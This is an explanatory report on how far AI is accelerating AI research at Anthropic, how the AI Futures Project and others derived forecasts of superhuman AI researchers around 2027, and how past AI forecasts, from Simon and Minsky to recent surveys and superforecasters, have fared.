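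The gap between speed and value in METR's (2026) survey suggests that people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped because it wasn't worth their time. Someone who uses AI to write three reports in the time one used to take is working three times as fast, but if only the first report is important, the value of their work increases by much less.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli makes the most detailed objection to crediting AI with most of the speed-up. He had checked METR's findings with public data, expecting to cast doubt on them, but largely confirmed them. By 22 November he had changed his mind, and he explains why in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

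He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that separates the speed of researchers from the speed of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the gain in researchers' speed "serial labor acceleration". A value of four means AI helps the company as much as if every employee could do four hours of work, including meetings, in one. Progress also depends on chips, so in the model, researchers who work seven times as fast raise its overall pace only about 1.6-fold.

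Tadepalli used the sevenfold figure in his earlier analysis but now finds its implications absurd. A company whose researchers really gained that much would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI. His percentages fit a rule in which output grows only with the square root of the number of staff, because people duplicate each other's work. By that rule, making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people, so giving up the AI would slow the company as much as losing 48 of every 49 researchers, or 98%.

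OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. At the median, they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The staff figure, which leaves 60% of the team, is equivalent to a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3 times. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress only 10–12% faster.

This comparison is less damaging than it looks because the baselines differ. The 1.3 is measured against GPT-5.2, which was already a capable assistant, so it excludes everything researchers had already gained from AI, while respondents to the Slack polls were asked about having no AI at all. OpenAI's staff may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect on progress to be larger than 10–12%, though not by much.

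He also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If Anthropic had expanded its experiments at twice the usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI. Tadepalli thinks some expansion of this kind is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

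That argument is weaker if Anthropic gave researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, since the extra experiments would then be an indirect result of AI. But chips are expensive and slow to build, so a company can't keep adding them as quickly as it can improve its software.

AI's share of the speed-up depends heavily on how large the total speed-up is. If progress doubled and experiments account for a factor of 1.24, the remaining factor is 2 ÷ 1.24, or 1.6. Researchers would have to be about seven times as fast to produce that, unless something else helped. If Ord's figure of 1.4 for the total is right, the remaining factor is only 1.13, which is close to what OpenAI's survey implies. A modest effect from AI therefore fits a total of 1.4 well but would leave much of a doubling unexplained.

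### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's two central guesses that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get roughly this figure is to credit AI with 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same method gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3.

They stress that this is far more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, even making researchers seven times as productive would not achieve this. It also puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

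The team then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
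| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, if a software-only singularity occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Project's own model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

If AI keeps improving at its present rate with no further acceleration, as the straight-line method assumes, its judgement about which experiments to run will probably pass the required level by the end of 2027.

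The automation figures come from Anthropic, which grades its research work from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works fully autonomously. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. No measured area had reached level 5.

Forecasts based on such a short record can differ widely. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 95% around the end of 2027. The spread of a new practice usually follows an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 95% in March 2027. Reaching 95% would not mean that people were no longer needed, and the last tasks to reach level 4 may be the hardest.

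The team's own model simulates how automation feeds back into research, using many different values for quantities that nobody knows exactly. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the few simulations where this happened, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the team also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May, which implies slower growth than most of those simulations had.

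Filtering this way assumes the 1.7 is correct, but a forecaster who thought such a result very unlikely also has reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then raise their estimate only to 25%. If the 10% were 2% instead, they should raise it to just over 60%. These error rates are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can estimate them well.

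The model may also have been wrong to begin with. Lifland and colleagues couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why it had missed the speed-up. That makes 4% a poor starting point, but it also weakens the February date, which comes from the same model.

The simpler methods don't need the model, and most of them give a date in the second half of 2027. These matching results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because several of the methods depend on data from one company and more than one uses the gains that staff report. The team also relied on its own judgement when it concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development.

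### From AI research to everything else

The forecast of a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also assumes that AI able to surpass AI researchers would soon surpass experts in other fields. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only whether AI is speeding up AI research. An AI that surpasses every AI researcher may still lack the data to surpass doctors, lawyers or managers, and collecting it could take years. People with long timelines mostly dispute this assumption, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about it.

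The forecast leaves very little time between a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. If the first has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, the second would have to follow by the end of that year in 71% of those cases to have a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. The required share is 50% at the bottom of the team's range and 93% at the top. Most of the simple methods give dates in the second half of 2027, which would leave six months at most.

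People who expect a fast transition can answer, as Greenblatt did to Patel, that automated researchers might find a way for AI to learn from few examples. Such researchers would also work much faster than people. But Anthropic's results so far can't confirm this, because they come from well-specified tasks with plentiful data and automatic grading.

Other people who follow the subject closely have changed their views in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, though not always as far. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 15–30% in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's assessment substantially raises his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected this kind of acceleration.

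### What outsiders cannot check

METR wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals and publish its conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, and wants the United States Congress to subpoena the full report. The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most here because it concerns whether the loop can sustain itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how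 to go faster, and so increase the risk that METR is worried about.

This is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding evidence about the size of the speed-up or AI's share of it. Anthropic could perhaps have published some of that evidence in less detail.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. Its staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In May, it had also publicly criticised Anthropic, concluding that the company's February report on the risk from automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). METR accepts donations but takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

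Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, so investors might welcome signs of a feedback loop. Yet in August Anthropic had claimed a speed-up of less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic had been the more cautious of the two on this point.

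Later assessments may reveal more. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees continuing access to its internal systems under a separate agreement. The company can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but the company has already answered one of the questions he said the report would cover. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic states in its latest filing for the share sale that it has crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one, judging by both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic and METR drew on the same data, so Anthropic's statement supports METR's reading of the figures more than it adds new evidence.

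Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, whose newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. DeepMind's success is therefore evidence that having the best AI does not give a company a large advantage. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up its own development, since a company can catch up by buying more chips or copying ideas, and DeepMind may be using AI to speed up its own research too.

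The best score on Epoch's public index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. If the whole industry were now moving at twice its earlier pace, the score should rise by about 28 points in 2027. A rise near 14 would count against a strong feedback loop, provided companies keep releasing their best models. They might not, and the index would then understate progress when outsiders most needed to measure it.

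## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts for 2027 will be easy to check within about a year. But people have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have already passed.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). Simon gave no date for this, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the reigning champion in a match.

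Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to be driving an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he put the first "ultraintelligent machine" at about 1994, give or take ten years.

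In a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. In 1960, for example, Simon said that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained enough other errors that his denial may well be true.

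The famous optimists weren't typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

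### The joke that AI is always twenty years away

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away against 95 dated predictions made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. Of these, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, more than in any other period of similar length. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

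They also checked a theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The evidence didn't support it, as only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the spreadsheet column they used recorded how someone reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the finding was mistaken.

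Armstrong then divided the predictions by what the forecasters did.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who work on AGI seem to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. This may be partly because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

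The sample was also narrow. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong also reduced each survey to its median answer, so the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists could count for no more than one optimist's prediction in a magazine column.

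### Why the joke is a poor base rate

Every forecast of AGI whose date has passed was too early, but that would be true however good the forecasters were, because until AGI exists, only forecasts that are too early can be proven wrong. The failures show that some forecasters were overconfident, but not whether today's forecasts are more likely to be too early or too late.

The dates researchers have given in AI Impacts' surveys haven't moved later by a year every year, as they would if researchers always expected AGI in twenty years. The dates below are medians from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

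| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Wait | Machines can do every occupation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

Over seven years, survey respondents' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by 21 years. Their expected date for the automation of every occupation moved much later before it moved earlier, so the surveys don't show a steady trend on both questions.

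Forecasts on Metaculus have moved further. Its median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the expected wait fell from 50 years to seven. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, especially on the site's easier question about "weakly general" AI. The two copies of its list from July 2026 give medians for that question eleven months apart, so a shift of a few months could mean nothing. The median could also move later while AI improves quickly, because somebody has to put a single system through every test the question requires, including an old video game that AI companies have little reason to bother with.

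The LEAP experts' median forecast of 2050 is 24 years away, which fits the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found. Forecasts of 2027 or 2030 are too soon to fit it. If the clustering is a sign that people are guessing, it should count against mid-range forecasts more than early ones, even though people usually tell the joke to dismiss the early ones.

Their other argument has held up better. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions of when AGI will arrive.

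### Who answers the surveys

In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at two conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues, and researchers from those venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves.

The survey's forecasts depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of being able to do every task, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance for given years, and their answers put it 34 years away. The published median combines the two sets of answers.

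About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey replied. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that people who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts found similar response rates across most of the groups it could compare. This is reassuring, but AI Impacts can't compare the opinions of people who never answered.

LEAP recruits a wider range of experts and surveys the same people repeatedly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Panelists take the questions seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

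The panel has existed only since June 2025, so we can't yet track its AGI date over time as we can with AI Impacts. But the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how much AI improved in that time, and nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

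LEAP's experts expect most of the panel to agree in 2050 that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and expects colleagues to take five years to accept it should therefore answer 2050.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked. Its task-length figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

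| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
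| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annual revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was well above most people's but still far too low. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI says its AI solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to confirm the solution. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected such a result in about 2054.

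Superforecasters had made a similar mistake before. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025.

The question about task length shows how the errors arise. When LEAP asked it on 20 April, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would require a doubling about every seven months, the pace of 2019 to 2025, so the experts seem to have expected a return to that trend. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about seven and a half hours. METR published the figure of just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. It had measured that model in March, so part of the experts' error came from an out-of-date starting figure.

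Todd's second explanation for his own errors is that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores only 2% can be just a few doublings away from 50%.

Nearly everyone correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. That deserves only modest credit, because national economies usually change slowly and predicting little change from the previous year is normally a good forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored the 2022 tournament and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. As individuals, neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

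### How far to trust the scores

Todd chose which questions to discuss and, as a member of LEAP, was grading himself as well as others. He is open about this and reports bad misses of his own. The timing of his article also affects the result, because by October a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by December may turn out to be too high.

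The misses also aren't independent. Anyone who expected AI progress to return to its pre-2024 pace was bound to guess too low on mathematics, programming and task length, so three such misses are closer to one mistake than to three separate ones.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median forecast was too low on a test of computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. These forecasters also leaned towards underestimating AI, but much less than Todd's examples suggest. They expected a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026.

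Superforecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than LEAP's experts did. They also expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did.

Forecasts about products have sometimes erred in the other direction, by expecting too much. The *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two right, five partly right and three wrong, according to Jason Lee. One of the wrong predictions was that AI agents would account for more than 5% of large retailers' online sales, but too few customers wanted agents to shop for them, even though agents were able to.

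Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18. In January 2026, Dario Amodei claimed that AI would handle most software engineering within six to 12 months. Under Todd's rule, that would happen between July 2026 and January 2029. The rule is a rough guide at best, because nobody knows whether the same correction works for longer forecasts.

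### AI 2027 and its authors

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has publicly explained why, so its record shows how one group responds to evidence.

| Date | Pace compared with the scenario | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | Scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027 |
| Early 2026 | About two-thirds | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
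| April 2026 | | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead in how much AI speeds up research | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (whole team) |

Observer (2026) reported that after the February assessment the group expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the medians Lee gives for an automated coder, a much narrower milestone, so Observer probably confused the two milestones.

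The grades imply that events will happen later than the scenario predicted. An event it placed at the end of 2027 was 33 months away when the group published. At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, that event would take about 50 months and arrive in spring 2029. At 70–90% of the pace, it would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. The grade also depends on what we measure. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

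The group's April dates were earlier because it changed one assumption slightly. It had assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and it shortened this to between 4 and 4.5 months. Six doublings would then take 24 to 27 months instead of 33.

In November, Lifland and colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which is a stronger claim than their scenario made. As Todd points out, the scenario showed the date they considered most likely, which was earlier than their median, as is normal for a lopsided forecast.

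Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group has moved its dates both earlier and later, so it doesn't seem to be defending a favourite date. But Kokotajlo's dates have shifted by about two years within twelve months. The latest change came mainly from one METR report, and another surprising report could shift them just as far.

### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

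Someone who forecasts benchmarks well has shown they understand how fast test scores are rising. To predict when AGI will arrive, they also need to know which abilities the tests leave out and how long AI will take to acquire them, and nobody has a track record of predicting either yet.

In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, at least 52 months later. AI reached 94% in about 13 months, roughly four times as fast. If the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI is too long by the same factor, AGI will arrive in six years, around 2032. But forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were much more accurate. If AGI depends on abilities that improve as gradually as workplace use has grown, the experts' date needs far less correction.

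The recent record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on AI progress slowing soon but give no reason for it. AI has now passed most of the old tests, yet the economy looks much as forecasters expected, which is a reason to doubt that high test scores prove AI can do whole jobs.

### When forecasters agree

Forecasts from surveys, Metaculus and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates since 2020. Sarma and colleagues think this strengthens the case for earlier dates, although they warn that every method has serious weaknesses. The agreement is weaker evidence if the forecasters make the same mistakes.

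Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by s years, and r measures how far their errors go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The typical error of the average of n forecasts is:

s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

If 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by only one year. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about seven years, and asking another 900 people would barely improve it.

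Errors in AI forecasts are probably correlated. Todd and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's measurements, and LEAP asks its members to forecast them. If METR's tasks don't represent ordinary work well, all of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters also read one another's forecasts, so a new date from a well-known group can shift others' dates without any new evidence about AI.

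Sarma and colleagues dispute the view that the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies spend on AI each year show that well-informed people expect AGI soon. They argue that the companies spending most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending isn't independent support for those forecasts. A company might also invest heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is close. The spending does make early AGI somewhat more likely, since it pays for the chips that progress depends on.

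Company leaders have a reason to promise quick results, because such promises help them raise money and recruit staff. By Todd's count, this seems to have made their short-range forecasts only a little too optimistic so far. Their dates for AGI will be harder to judge, because most of them haven't said what would count as AGI.
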